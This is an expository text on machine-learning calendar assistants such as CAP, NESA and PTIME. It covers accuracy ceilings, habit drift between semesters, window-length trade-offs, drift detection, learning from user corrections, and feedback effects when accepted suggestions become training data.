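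Researchers can be surer of the limit on accuracy when they create the problem themselves. In one of Kolter and Maloof's artificial tests, the program had to learn whether the sum of two numbers was below a threshold, which changed during the test. The researchers gave 10 percent of the training examples the wrong answer. The program was still right about 96 to 98 percent of the time just before each change, because the test examples had correct answers. A learner can therefore be more reliable than the records it learns from. A real calendar has no corrected copy to test against, and Kolter and Maloof found the professor's habits too complex to analyze the way they had analyzed an artificial problem.

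The calendar test in *PEARL* also has known answers. Its designers gave ten invented users hidden priorities and created 104 scheduling conflicts for each, with exactly one right choice per conflict. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, chose wrongly 35 percent of the time when picking one of five overlapping events. Giving a smaller model up to 20 past decisions instead of one didn't reliably reduce its errors. The researchers then trained a language model to keep and revise a short list of the user's priorities. Its average error rate was 55 percent lower than that of the strongest alternative, so much of the error had come from the learners.

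### The arithmetic of a ceiling

In any situation, a learner does best by suggesting the choice that the user is most likely to make. The ceiling is therefore

ceiling = Σ (share of meetings in a situation × probability of the likeliest choice in it)

Suppose that the recorded features determine 60 percent of a professor's start times. For the other 40 percent, the professor picks at random among four equally good slots. A perfect learner gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second:

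0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.70

No learner can average more than 70 percent exact matches. A program that scored 63 percent would already have reached nine-tenths of that limit, with room to improve by only 7 percentage points despite its 37 percent error rate.

A learner could still beat the ceiling by luck over a short period. In 100 meetings, it would guess about ten of the 40 random start times correctly, but it could easily get five or fifteen, for a score of 65 or 75 percent.

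The ceiling also depends on the number of good slots. It would be 80 percent with two and 65 percent with eight. If there were four and the professor chose one of them 40 percent of the time, the ceiling would be 76 percent, because the learner could always suggest that slot.

Missing information can produce the same ceiling. Suppose the professor holds 40 percent of meetings in whichever of four rooms is free, and each room is equally likely to be the free one. A program without access to room bookings again has a ceiling of 70 percent. If the developers gave it access, the ceiling would rise to 100 percent. Extra information would not raise the ceiling for the interchangeable start times, because nothing the program could look up determines the professor's choice.

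Researchers could estimate the limit on accuracy by grouping meetings with identical features and checking how often the user made the same choice within each group. But if the features include attendees' names, many groups contain only one meeting, and the choice in those groups looks perfectly predictable. Leaving out the names makes the groups larger but hides habits that concern particular people.

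### Confident and doubtful errors

A program's confidence is another clue to the cause of its errors. When Blum let Winnow leave some fields blank, each specialist divided its vote among the outcomes it remembered. If three of its last five meetings were on Friday and two were on Monday, it gave three-fifths of its vote to Friday and two-fifths to Monday. The program made a suggestion only if one outcome received a large enough share of the total vote.

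When a user chooses between two days arbitrarily, or for a reason missing from the program's data, the past outcomes vary and the vote tends to be divided. But the vote may be almost unanimous before a one-off event. If a professor has always met students in her office, for example, the program will suggest the office with high confidence for a meeting she has to hold at an airport.

Errors that disappear when a program makes only confident suggestions are therefore more likely to come from missing information or interchangeable choices. Those that remain are more likely to come from one-off events or from a habit that has just changed. Winnow was still wrong about 14 percent of User A's durations when it made suggestions for only half of the meetings. Accuracy in predicting the day of User A's meetings fell somewhat when Blum set the threshold very high. Blum could not explain this, but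 a few one-off events might have caused it, since the program makes few suggestions at that threshold.

A confidence score doesn't show whether information is missing or the choices are interchangeable, because the vote is split in both cases. To tell which is true, a developer has to add information and see whether accuracy improves, or ask the user whether the rejected suggestion would have been just as good.

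### Giving credit for acceptable choices

If several slots are equally good, the simplest remedy is to count any of them as correct. A perfect learner would then score 100 percent in the example with the four start times. But a calendar records only the slot the user picked, so researchers need another way to find out which others would have been acceptable.

In *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, Oh and Smith (2005) used simulated users whose preferences they knew. In one experiment, the agent learned which existing meeting a user would give up for a more important one. If a user with five meetings gave up the budget review, the agent learned that the review was easier to move than the new meeting and no harder to move than the other four. Each such decision provided five comparisons, and the agent also stored each comparison in reverse, making ten training examples.

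After seeing 10 to 15 decisions, the best learner picked the same meeting as the user more than 90 percent of the time. With partial credit for reasonable choices, its score was above 95 percent. Oh and Smith counted a choice as reasonable if, under the user's true preferences, its probability of being bumped was within 0.1 of that of the user's choice. The test had only 35 decisions, so the extra five percentage points amount to about two decisions.

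These scores are much higher than CAP's, but the simulated users were also much easier to predict. They followed a fixed formula, and the agent already had the value they placed on each feature of a meeting. They had no unexpected trips and no reasons for their choices that were hidden from the agent.

Learning from comparisons has an advantage when choices are interchangeable. If a professor picks two o'clock over three o'clock as often as the reverse, the comparisons cancel out and the agent can conclude that both are fine. It still can't predict which the professor will pick next, so the limit on exact matches stays the same.

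In another experiment, Oh and Smith's agent learned which times of day a user preferred. The fuller the calendar was when the user proposed a time, the less weight the agent gave the proposal, because someone else might already have taken the better slots. A proposal counted 0.9 in favor of a slot if the calendar was 10 percent full, but only 0.2 if it was 80 percent full. If the user refused a free slot, the refusal counted fully against that slot.

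This rule treats choices in an empty calendar as the best evidence, whereas Mitchell and colleagues named the empty calendar as a source of unpredictable choices. Both views can be right, because when every slot is free, a person who prefers mornings can choose one, while a person with no preference may pick any time.

Oh and Smith had this agent schedule a new series of meetings and measured how well the times suited the simulated user, on a scale from −1 to 1, instead of counting exact matches. The average was within 0.04 of what the user's true preferences would have achieved, at a 95 percent confidence level. This measure tests the advice better because it doesn't penalize the agent for swapping one good slot for another. But it requires knowing the user's true preferences, which nobody knows for a real professor.

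### Reading titles and learning from many users

Richer input can supply some of the missing information. CAP relied on fields such as the type of event, and could not use the wording of a title like "Late lunch in downtown". In *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) described NESA, a neural network that could use this wording. It processed both the words and the individual letters of a title, which helped it handle abbreviations and misspellings such as "Metting". It combined the title with the event's duration, the user's identity and a grid of the events already in that week, then gave a probability for each of the week's 168 hours.

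Kim and colleagues also pooled data from many people, because one person's calendar provides few examples. Their main data set had 593,207 events from 859 Google Calendar users, or about 690 per user, which is between the numbers CAP had for User B and User A. Pooling lets the program learn what "lunch" usually means from everyone's calendar, so it needs one person's events only to learn that person's habits.

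| | Correct hour, percent | Correct hour among five suggestions, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Forest of 1,000 decision trees | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| NESA | 6.0 | 21.6 |

Kim and colleagues intended the forest of decision trees as a stronger version of CAP's method, but it lacked many of CAP's features, such as the attendees' positions, because standard calendar files don't contain them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how CAP itself would have done. NESA's 6 percent also isn't comparable with CAP's 32 percent for User B's start times, because CAP was given the day, while NESA had to predict both the day and the hour.

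Kim and colleagues removed parts of NESA one at a time to find out which information mattered. Its accuracy fell from 6.2 to 4.2 percent without the part that processed the week's other events, but only to 5.9 percent without the user's identity. The other events therefore contain a lot of useful information, including some about the user's habits. The researchers removed the words and letters of titles separately but not together, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the titles contributed overall.

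A further test used 1,354 meetings with several attendees, and 217 of the 260 people involved were new to the program. NESA found the correct hour 9.6 percent of the time, or 27.4 percent when allowed five suggestions. This is the best evidence that pooling can help a new user, but pooling alone wasn't enough. Two simpler programs that had learned from the same pooled data were right less than 0.5 percent of the time, which Kim and colleagues attributed to the unfamiliar users.

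Many of the 168 hours may have been equally suitable, but exact matching counts all but one of them as wrong, so NESA's low scores don't show that people schedule their lives almost at random. The researchers therefore also gave half credit to suggestions that were one hour off or at the right hour on the day before or after. This is only a rough substitute for asking the user. Dinner at six may be as good as dinner at seven, but an hour's difference matters a great deal for a lecture, and a visitor who leaves on Tuesday can't meet on Wednesday.

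Interpreting the titles of calendar events was a research problem in 2018. Language models can now do it without special training, but they still can't use a reason that nobody has entered in the calendar.

### What calendars leave out

In *Rhythm of Work* (2023), Sun, Mok and colleagues compared office workers' stated preferences with their actual meetings at a large technology company. They surveyed 165 employees, 101 of whom let the researchers link their answers to records of their meetings. They also analyzed 6.9 million online meetings that 211,000 employees attended in October 2022.

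About 20 percent of the people surveyed had no strong preference about the time of day, as long as a meeting was within their working hours. For them, many slots may be interchangeable. The others often had reasons that a calendar would not contain. One thought best in the morning and wanted to keep it free of meetings. An employee the researchers had interviewed before the survey had to take a daughter to daycare.

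Some choices that seem arbitrary may also depend on the surrounding meetings. A quarter of respondents wanted few or no gaps between meetings, while more than 60 percent wanted gaps for rest or other work. A program that evaluates each slot separately may rate two o'clock and three o'clock equally, even if only a meeting at two would leave time to prepare for a seminar at four.

Across all the meetings people attended, the times did not clearly match their stated preferences. The match was better for meetings they had organized themselves. One employee explained that customers set the times of more than half of the day's meetings. Meeting times also depended on workload. People with less than an hour of meetings a day had most of them around noon, while those with five hours or more had them spread throughout the day because they had run out of better times.

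Sun and colleagues concluded that busy people's behavior may not be a reliable guide to their preferences. The evidence comes from a single company and mostly from online meetings, but the problem is likely to arise wherever other people control someone's time.

This does not necessarily lower the limit on accuracy for a program like CAP, which only has to predict what will go into the calendar. If an important customer always insists on Monday at eight, CAP can learn to suggest that time and predict it correctly every week, even if the professor hates it. The same record would mislead an agent that negotiated for the professor, because the agent might offer Monday at eight to other people.

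Sun and colleagues therefore recommended asking users directly about their preferences. Asking can also help with one-off events, which past data won't reveal. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate phone apps, includes some requirements that the agent can learn only by asking. The agent can infer some of what the user wants from a dated history of the user's activity, such as a monthly transfer to a savings account, but the history doesn't contain the answer for these "ask-only" requirements. A calendar program could likewise ask whether the professor will be on campus on Thursday before it suggests her office.

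## Keeping up when habits change between semesters

CAP's accuracy fell for both users around January, June and September, when university timetables change, and usually recovered afterwards. A professor who taught on Tuesday mornings in the fall may teach on Monday afternoons in the spring, and the meetings she fits around her classes have to move too.

*Drift* is a change over time in what the user decides in the same situation. If a professor who used to give students an hour starts giving them half an hour, her habit has drifted, because the same request now has a different answer. It hasn't drifted if more students ask for meetings but she still gives each of them an hour.

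Winnow had the same problem. Blum plotted how accurately it predicted the location of User A's meetings, and the larger dips roughly match the semester boundaries. Winnow learned after every meeting, so CAP's slow overnight learning can't be the only cause. A program also can't learn a seminar's new room until somebody has booked it.

Changed habits may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Semester boundaries also bring exams, holidays and travel, which lead to more one-off meetings. These would lower accuracy even if the old habits resumed a week later, and in that case discarding old records in response would reduce it further. The dips alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

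### Learning time and task time

Mitchell and colleagues compared two "time constants". The *learning time* is how long a program needs to collect enough data to learn a habit, and the *task time* is how long the habit lasts. For CAP, the learning time was one to two months and the task time was about four months, or one semester. Learning can help only if the learning time is shorter than the task time.

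The size of the gap between CAP's learning time and the length of the semester also matters. CAP can use what it learns for three-quarters of the semester if learning takes one month, but for only half if learning takes two. Suppose that 30 percent of its suggestions are right while it is learning and 60 percent are right afterwards. Its average for the semester would be 52.5 percent if it learned in one month and 45 percent if it took two.

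Learning time depends on how quickly meetings accumulate. User A's records average about 16 meetings a week, or about 70 to 140 in one to two months. A colleague with four meetings a week would need four to eight months to collect as many, which is longer than a semester.

Some habits last longer than others. The day of a seminar may change every semester, while a professor may schedule hour-long meetings with doctoral students throughout her career. Koychev found that a program that learned from all of User A's past meetings still did slightly better than CAP. This suggests that many habits outlasted the semester, although the program also had different features.

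### A seminar that moves to Friday

Suppose a weekly seminar moves from Monday to Friday between semesters. How soon a program suggests Friday depends on how it reduces the influence of older meetings.

A two-month window contains about nine seminars, all on Mondays at first. Each week a Friday seminar replaces a Monday one in the window. After four weeks the window holds four Fridays and five Mondays, so Monday is still the most common day. Friday becomes the most common day after the fifth week, and the program makes its first correct suggestion in the sixth. CAP's window held 180 meetings, about 11 weeks at User A's average rate, so Friday would need six weeks to become the most common day.

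CAP also kept its old rules, which could delay the switch further. Suppose the Monday rule was right for all 30 of last year's seminars, and CAP scores it on its whole record but scores a new Friday rule on the latest nine seminars. After five Fridays, the old rule has been right in 30 of 35 cases (86 percent) and the new one in five of nine (56 percent). The new rule doesn't overtake the old one until the eighth Friday. Scoring every rule on the same recent meetings would avoid this delay. But if the seminar goes back to Mondays next fall, a program that kept the old rule doesn't have to relearn it.

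Blum's specialist for the same seminar switches after only three Fridays. It adapts faster than the two-month window because it uses only the latest five seminars, however many other meetings are on the calendar.

The MIT agent deletes its oldest cases when its memory is full. It predicts responses instead of days, so the equivalent change is when a professor who always accepted the seminar starts declining it. The agent's scoring formula gives recent cases no more weight than equally similar old ones. Until the agent deletes the old acceptances, they can therefore outweigh the new refusals. But if the professor declines because she now teaches at that hour, the features that describe conflicts will differ from last semester's. Her recent refusals will then be closer matches than the old acceptances, and a few of them may be enough to change the prediction.

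Kozierok and Maes wanted to test whether older cases should lose influence gradually instead of disappearing all at once. *Exponential fading* is a common way to reduce influence gradually. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compares it with a fixed window. Once the window has moved past an abrupt change, it drops the old pattern completely, while fading halves the old pattern's influence every half-life.

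For the seminar, suppose each occurrence counts eight-ninths as much as the one after it. The total weight of a long record is then equal to that of nine full-strength seminars, the same as in the two-month window. After *k* Fridays, the Mondays have a share of

(8/9)^k

of the total weight. This is 55 percent after five weeks and 49 percent after six, so fading takes a week longer than the window to switch. After nine weeks the Mondays still have 35 percent of the weight, whereas the window contains none. Faster fading would switch sooner, but it would also give more influence to a single unusual week.

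### An event that happens once a year

Rare events create the opposite problem. If a committee visits the department every April and always meets in the dean's conference room, CAP's window no longer contains that meeting by July, so the trees CAP grows the following spring can't use it. An old rule might still cover the visit, but only if CAP formed one from a single meeting.

Blum saw this as a general weakness of a fixed window, which can lose rare but useful events and still adapt too slowly to small changes. A specialist for the committee's visits keeps its last five outcomes, no matter how old they are. It abstains on the first visit and can suggest the right room from the second one onward, even with hundreds of other meetings in between.

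Counting events instead of days makes learning slow when a rare event changes. If the committee has met in the same room for five years and then moves, the specialist will need three more years to learn the new room. A sensible user would correct the suggestion each April and hardly notice, but a memory of the same number of events can cover a short time for a weekly seminar and a very long time for an annual visit.

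### How long a window should be

The choice of window is a compromise between having too few examples and having outdated ones. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the standard analysis for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a professor will accept an invitation. Apart from constant factors, learning from the latest *r* examples adds at most this much to the error of the best available rule:

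extra error ≈ √(d/r) + Δr

Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, a measure of the complexity of the rules the program can learn. It is the largest number of examples that such rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for rules that divide the day at a single hour, such as "accept anything after ten" or "accept anything before ten". The drift rate Δ is the most that any rule's error can change from one example to the next.

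The first term falls as the window gets longer, because a larger sample contains fewer coincidences. The second term rises, because the oldest examples come from habits that have had longer to change. The two balance when

r ≈ (d/Δ²)^(1/3)

and each is then about (dΔ)^(1/3). For example:

| Complexity *d* | Drift per meeting Δ | Best window *r* | Error from too few examples | Error from outdated examples |
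|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When habits change eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the extra error doubles. When the rules are eight times as complex, the best window is twice as long, because the program needs more data to choose among them. The formula omits the constants, so it can show how the window should change but not how many meetings a real calendar program should keep.

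Mazzetto and Upfal credit Barve and Long (1996) with showing that, under these assumptions, no method can improve on the cube root by more than a constant factor. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) proves the same cube-root dependence for an efficient algorithm whose rules separate examples with a flat boundary, even when random errors affect some of the recorded answers.

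*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) also shows this trade-off in experiments, comparing windows of 100 to 2,000 examples for a program that detects anomalies in data. After a change, the program adapted more slowly with the longest window than with the shortest, but eventually performed better. A window of 1,000 performed second best, with a considerably shorter delay than 2,000. In the end, the researchers combined several models with windows of different lengths, much as Bach and Maloof paired a learner that used all past data with one that used only recent data.

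### Why a semester fits the formula poorly

The formula assumes that habits change slightly at each step, but a university calendar may stay almost the same for four months and then change in a day.

Suppose a new semester raises the error of last semester's best rules by 30 percentage points, and nothing else changes during the next 275 meetings. If Δ must cover the largest single change, it is 0.3. With a complexity of 8, the formula recommends a window of about four meetings, which would waste most of the data for the rest of the semester. If Δ is instead the average change per meeting, it is about 0.001 and the recommended window is 200. On the first day of the semester, nearly all the meetings in that window are outdated. By the end, the program could safely use all 275 meetings since the change, but the window excludes 75 of them.

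No fixed window length is right throughout the semester. In this example, a program that keeps using the latest 200 meetings from last semester has an extra error of about 0.5, with 0.2 from the limited sample and 0.3 from the change in habits. A program that uses only new meetings reaches the same error after 32 of them, since √(8/32) is 0.5. At User A's rate of 16 meetings a week, the old records give the lower error for about two weeks. After that, the program should use only the new records and let the window grow until the next semester.

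Mazzetto and Upfal's method adjusts the window without knowing the drift rate. It starts with only the latest example in the window, then repeatedly compares the latest *r* examples with the latest 2*r*. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, it doubles the window. If the difference is larger, some of the older examples probably come from a different pattern, so it keeps the shorter window.

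The guarantee for Mazzetto and Upfal's method depends on how far the habits in the window are from today's, not on how often they changed. If a professor alternates weekly between two rooms for a few of her meetings, her habits change every week but never move far from where they started. A window chosen from the drift rate alone would be short, but Mazzetto and Upfal's method can keep using her old records.

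For a calendar, though, the published test is too conservative. Four weeks into the semester, the latest 64 meetings are all from the new semester, but half of the latest 128 are from the old one. In the example, the error of last semester's best rules would differ by about 0.15 between the two samples. If the constant in the formula is 1, the program stops enlarging the window only when the difference exceeds a threshold of at least 4/√64, or 0.5. It would therefore double the window and include the outdated meetings. A developer could lower the threshold, but would lose the guarantee. The proof also assumes that examples are independent, which isn't true of ten weekly meetings that a secretary enters in one afternoon.

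### Detecting the change

Another approach is to watch for a sudden rise in errors. *When to Retrain* (2026) tests a detector called ADWIN, which splits a program's recent record into an earlier and a later part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, the detector reports a change and the program is retrained.

In that study, the detector needed at least 300 examples before it could start. User A would take more than 18 weeks to supply them, and the semester would be over by then. The detector's sensitivity was also hard to set. At the chosen setting it gave no false alarms during calibration, but at a slightly stricter one it occasionally missed an abrupt change completely.

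A detector for one person's calendar would have to work with far fewer examples. If a program is normally right 65 percent of the time, its accuracy over 32 meetings has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so even a 15-point drop over two weeks could be chance. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that detectors with long windows may miss rapid changes, while those with short windows may miss gradual ones.

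### What stays the same

Blum tested discarding the weakest experts in Weighted Majority, and the results are indirect evidence that a new semester makes only part of what a program has learned out of date. If different features became important each semester, the program would soon need pairs of features it had already discarded.

When Weighted Majority predicted the day of User A's meetings from 34 features, it was right 55.8 percent of the time, whether it kept all its experts or discarded those whose weight had fallen below 1/100,000 of the highest. A much harsher cut-off of 1/100 reduced accuracy to 51.7 percent. Blum concluded that the important features mostly stay the same, but what they predict changes. For instance, a seminar's name remains a good guide to its day, though the day may be different.

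Many pairs of features overlap, so one pair could have substituted for another that the program had discarded. The evidence also comes from one professor over two years. Still, it suggests that a program should keep what it has learned about which features matter and relearn only the outcomes. Blum's specialists come close to this, since their short memories can change quickly while their weights preserve some of what was learned in earlier semesters.

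More abstract rules could preserve even more. If a professor's ten o'clock class moves from Tuesday to Thursday, the rule "no meetings on Tuesday at nine" becomes wrong, but "no meetings in the hour before a class" still holds as long as the program can see the new timetable. Kozierok and Maes likewise expected general preferences to change less often than preferences for particular times. But abstraction can't help with a fact that somebody has to announce, such as the seminar's new day.

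Lin and Hsu's *Hierarchical Concept Learning for Personal Calendar Agents* describes a Taiwanese agent that learns more general rules by grouping activities. For example, swimming and jogging both count as exercise, which is a kind of leisure. If a user prefers to swim in the afternoon, the agent can suggest an afternoon for jogging too. Its decision trees start with the broadest categories and use narrower ones only where the user's preferences differ.

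Lin and Hsu compared these trees with ordinary ID3 trees on twelve tasks. The trees with categories were more accurate on nine, equally accurate on one and very slightly less accurate on two. The largest gain, from 80.9 to 94.4 percent, was for one user's preferences about the order of activities. However, Lin and Hsu generated the training examples from two users' stated criteria, and they didn't test whether the broader rules stayed accurate after a change of semester.

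### Help from the user

The user often knows about a change before the agent has any evidence of it. Kozierok and Maes planned to let users mark parts of their recent behavior as a poor guide to the future. This would suit a university well, because everyone knows when the semester ends. A professor could mark last semester's days and times as outdated but keep the usual length of her meetings. Marking everything would be simpler, but it would leave the agent with almost no basis for its predictions in the first few weeks.

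Lin and Hsu's agent instead learns about changes from the user's corrections. It gives each restriction a value *r* between −1 for "forbidden" and 1 for "allowed". When the user changes a suggestion, the agent computes

new r = αR + (1 − α) × old r

where *R* is the user's latest answer and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent has a value of 1 for meetings on Friday afternoon, and the user now forbids them. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value becomes 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18, so the fourth correction changes its sign. A higher rate would need fewer corrections but would also make the agent overreact to a single exception.

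To test this, the researchers randomly generated 1,500 rules about restrictions and 1,500 about preferences, then changed them at random to simulate a user changing their mind. On average, the agent needed about two to five updates to adapt to a changed restriction and three to six for a changed preference. For a weekly activity, that would be about as slow as the windows and specialists in the seminar example.

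The agent also checks whether the user's calendar contradicts the user's stated preferences. It uses the same kind of average to keep a running estimate of how often each preference is violated. For instance, a professor may tell the agent that she dislikes morning meetings and then schedule four in a row. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate rises from zero to 0.59. If the estimate exceeds the agent's limit, the agent suggests that she ignore the old preference.

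Such an alert shows the user the agent's outdated assumption and leaves the decision to them. This matters because, as Lin and Hsu pointed out, a scheduled time is a compromise with other people's needs. The professor may still dislike mornings, in which case an agent that updated its records without asking would record the wrong preference. Lin and Hsu tested the updates but not the alerts, so their experiments don't show how often users would find an alert helpful.

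### The cost of a wrong expiry date

A fixed window in effect gives every record an expiry date. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, measured what happens when such dates are wrong. In their simulations, a language model used a list of facts about its surroundings, such as which paths were open and what things cost. These facts changed without notice, and the model could use some of its actions to recheck them. When it never rechecked, it succeeded in 85.8 percent of the steps that relied on a fact that still held, but only 6.3 percent of the steps that relied on a fact that had changed.

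One policy rechecked facts on a fixed schedule based on published estimates of how long each type of fact lasts. An "eager" policy rechecked the most doubtful fact whenever its budget allowed. The researchers' own method, ERRAND, rechecked a fact only when resolving the doubt seemed worth the cost. The success rates in a simulated world of software tools were as follows:

| Percent successful | Slowest drift | Five times faster | Ten times faster |
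|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 68.3 | 58.2 | 46.7 |
| Eager rechecking | 66.0 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| ERRAND | 69.7 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

The fixed schedule did nearly as well as ERRAND when facts changed slowly, but it lost more than 21 percentage points as the drift increased tenfold, while ERRAND lost only about two. A calendar program has an advantage over these agents because a university publishes its semester dates in advance. An expiry date that follows the academic calendar should therefore do better than one that assumes every habit lasts 180 meetings.

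Wu and colleagues also had ERRAND assume that a fact never becomes true again once it has changed, which reduced success from 71.3 to 66.3 percent. ERRAND normally allows for a return, so its estimate of the chance that an unchecked fact is outdated levels off below 100 percent. For one group of facts, which changed at a rate of 0.002 per step and changed back at 0.0025, it levels off at 0.002/0.0045, or 44 percent. The result supports CAP's practice of keeping old rules, since a seminar may return to Mondays every fall. Koychev's method in *Tracking Changing User Interests through Prior-Learning of Context* also relies on habits returning when it recovers old meetings that fit the current context.

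More rechecking didn't always lead to more success. With no limit on rechecking, the eager policy used 70.7 percent of its steps to recheck facts and succeeded 67.4 percent of the time, while ERRAND used 11.0 percent and succeeded 71.4 percent. ERRAND skips facts that are almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, because rechecking them would rarely change what the agent does.

In these simulated tasks, a recheck used up one of the agent's actions, but a question from a calendar program interrupts a person, so choosing the questions well matters even more. In September, the program could ask whether the weekly seminar is still on Monday, since one answer would improve a whole semester of suggestions. It could wait until April to ask about the committee's conference room.

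## What changing habits mean for agents trained on observed behavior

A calendar records what someone chose from the options available at the time. A professor who held every student meeting on a Tuesday afternoon may have liked Tuesdays, or she may have been teaching every other afternoon. Both explanations fit her records until her timetable changes. If Thursday afternoons then become free, a program that has learned to imitate her will keep suggesting Tuesday, even if she would have preferred Thursday all along.

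Any agent that learns from a person's recorded actions has this problem, including a language model that reads old e-mail and calendar entries.

### Separating preferences from constraints

Oh and Smith based their calendar agent on revealed preference theory, an economic theory Samuelson described in 1948, which holds that people's choices reveal their preferences. But they treated each choice as noisy evidence of what a user prefers, because the user also has to consider other people and existing meetings.

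Besides discounting times chosen in a full calendar, their agent took account of rank. Oh and Smith assumed an organization in which the preferences of higher-ranked people usually win. A time that the user agrees on with a junior colleague is then better evidence of the user's own preference than a time set by the director. The agent gives each time of day a score:

score = w₁ × proposals + w₂ × confirmed meetings − w₃ × refusals

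The first two counts include the discounts, and the weights determine how much each kind of evidence matters.

Suppose a professor never proposes meetings at eight o'clock. She attends three at that hour because the director called them, and she refuses a student's request for the same time. A plain count gives three meetings in favor of eight o'clock and one refusal against it. If each of the director's meetings counts for only a fifth of a normal one, and all three weights are 1, the score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the agent treats eight o'clock as a time she dislikes.

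This correction works only for constraints that the agent can observe. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) reports on interviews with managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California. Interviewees mentioned preferences such as no Friday afternoon meetings because of childcare and no late meetings on carpool days. A calendar would show the empty Friday afternoons but not the reason for them, so an agent could not know when the childcare arrangement ended.

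Oh and Smith also assumed that users pick whatever looks best at the moment, but acknowledged that a person may save a favorite slot for an important meeting that isn't on the calendar yet. A professor who keeps Wednesday mornings free for this reason might appear to dislike them. The simulated users' time-of-day preferences never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could tell a changed constraint from a changed preference.

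A developer can reduce the problem by storing the times that were available along with the time chosen. If the records show that Thursday afternoon was never free, the agent has no evidence about whether the professor likes it, and can offer it when it becomes free. A program that stored only the chosen times would find no meetings on Thursday afternoon and rank it last.

### Judging an agent by its recent results

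CAP's errors clustered around semester boundaries, so its average accuracy overstated how well it performed in those weeks. This difference matters most when an agent acts without asking the user first.

In the earlier example of automatic scheduling, a correct entry saved 30 seconds and a wrong one took ten minutes to sort out. Suppose an agent makes ten automatic entries a week during a 17-week semester, and most of its errors come in the first two weeks:

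| | Entries | Wrong | Accuracy, percent | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 20 | 8 | 60 | −74 |
| Other 15 weeks | 150 | 2 | 99 | 54 |
| Whole semester | 170 | 10 | 94 | −20 |

Over the whole semester, the agent wastes 20 minutes. If it only made suggestions during the first two weeks, instead of entering meetings automatically, it would save 54 minutes, minus the short time people would spend checking those suggestions. A developer who looked only at the 94 percent average would miss this and might turn off automatic entries altogether.

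The agent's permission to act should therefore depend on its recent results. It could, for example, lose permission after two errors in its last ten entries. At the start of the semester, it would make the second error after about five entries, on average, with about 19 minutes lost instead of 74. During the other 15 weeks, the chance of two errors in any given ten entries would be less than 1 percent, so the rule would rarely interrupt an agent that was working well.

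After losing permission, the agent can keep making suggestions and regain permission once enough of them are right. But the rule requires somebody to report errors promptly. If nobody notices for two weeks that a room is wrong, the agent may make many more bad entries. At a university, it would be safer to suspend permission on the first day of every semester.

The confidence formula in the MIT agent doesn't provide the same protection. If the five closest cases all come from last semester and have the same action, the formula gives the maximum confidence of 1. The agent would then act automatically, even if the user had just corrected several similar decisions that fell outside the closest five.

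### When suggestions become training data

Accepted suggestions become training data, as they did in CAP, so an agent can also delay its own adaptation.

Suppose a secretary accepts the suggested length of a student meeting 40 percent of the time without thinking about it. The rest of the time she makes her own decision. She used to choose 60 minutes, but this semester she would choose 30 minutes in 80 percent of cases and 60 minutes in the other 20 percent. If the agent continues to suggest 60, the share of new meetings recorded as 60 minutes will be

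0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

Sixty minutes therefore remains the most common length, and an agent that suggests the most common recent value will never switch. Its measured accuracy is 52 percent, although the secretary would choose 60 minutes only 20 percent of the time on her own. If the agent had started by suggesting 30 minutes, 88 percent of the new records would be for 30 minutes. The same habits can thus produce very different records, depending on the agent's first suggestion.

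One remedy is to give accepted suggestions less weight than values the secretary types herself. If an accepted suggestion counts half as much as a typed value, the new records give 60 minutes a weight of 0.26 and 30 minutes a weight of 0.48, so the agent will switch to 30. The right weight for accepted suggestions depends on how often people accept them without thinking, which developers could estimate by hiding some suggestions at random.

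Some evidence of such behavior comes from PTIME, the SRI calendar manager for which Weber and Pollack simulated users. PTIME offered a list of possible schedules for each meeting request. Berry and colleagues found that one of the first three was usually acceptable, and they suspected that people might simply have taken the first acceptable one without looking for the best. They cited Palen's research on group calendars, which describes scheduling as often a search for something good enough. But they didn't measure how this affected what PTIME learned, and Mitchell and colleagues' accuracy tests couldn't isolate the effect in CAP. The evidence from these two programs therefore doesn't establish how large the effect is in a real calendar.

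PTIME learned by comparing the schedule the user selected with the others on the list, which typically showed ten schedules, according to *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018). If a user picks the second schedule and stops reading, the program could infer that the user prefers it to the other nine, but the user has rejected only the first. A more careful program would compare the selected schedule only with those listed above it.

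PTIME's list included, by design, some schedules that differed from those it ranked highest. A user whose habits had changed was therefore more likely to see a suitable option than with a single suggestion. Still, an option near the bottom of the list won't help a user who takes the first acceptable one.

### Combining stated preferences with learning

PTIME's users also stated their preferences before the program had any decisions to learn from, by sorting seven considerations into four groups by importance. The considerations included the meeting's time, duration, location and participants, and any overlap with other meetings. The program then converted the users' answers into numerical weights.

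Berry and colleagues wanted these weights to reflect how the considerations interact, which a simple weighted sum can't do. They used a version of the *Choquet integral*:

score = Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ measures how well a schedule satisfies consideration *i*, from 0 to 1, and aᵢ is its importance. The second sum covers every pair of considerations. A positive aᵢⱼ raises the score of schedules that do reasonably well on both *i* and *j*. With seven considerations, there are seven individual weights and 21 pair weights, or 28 for each user.

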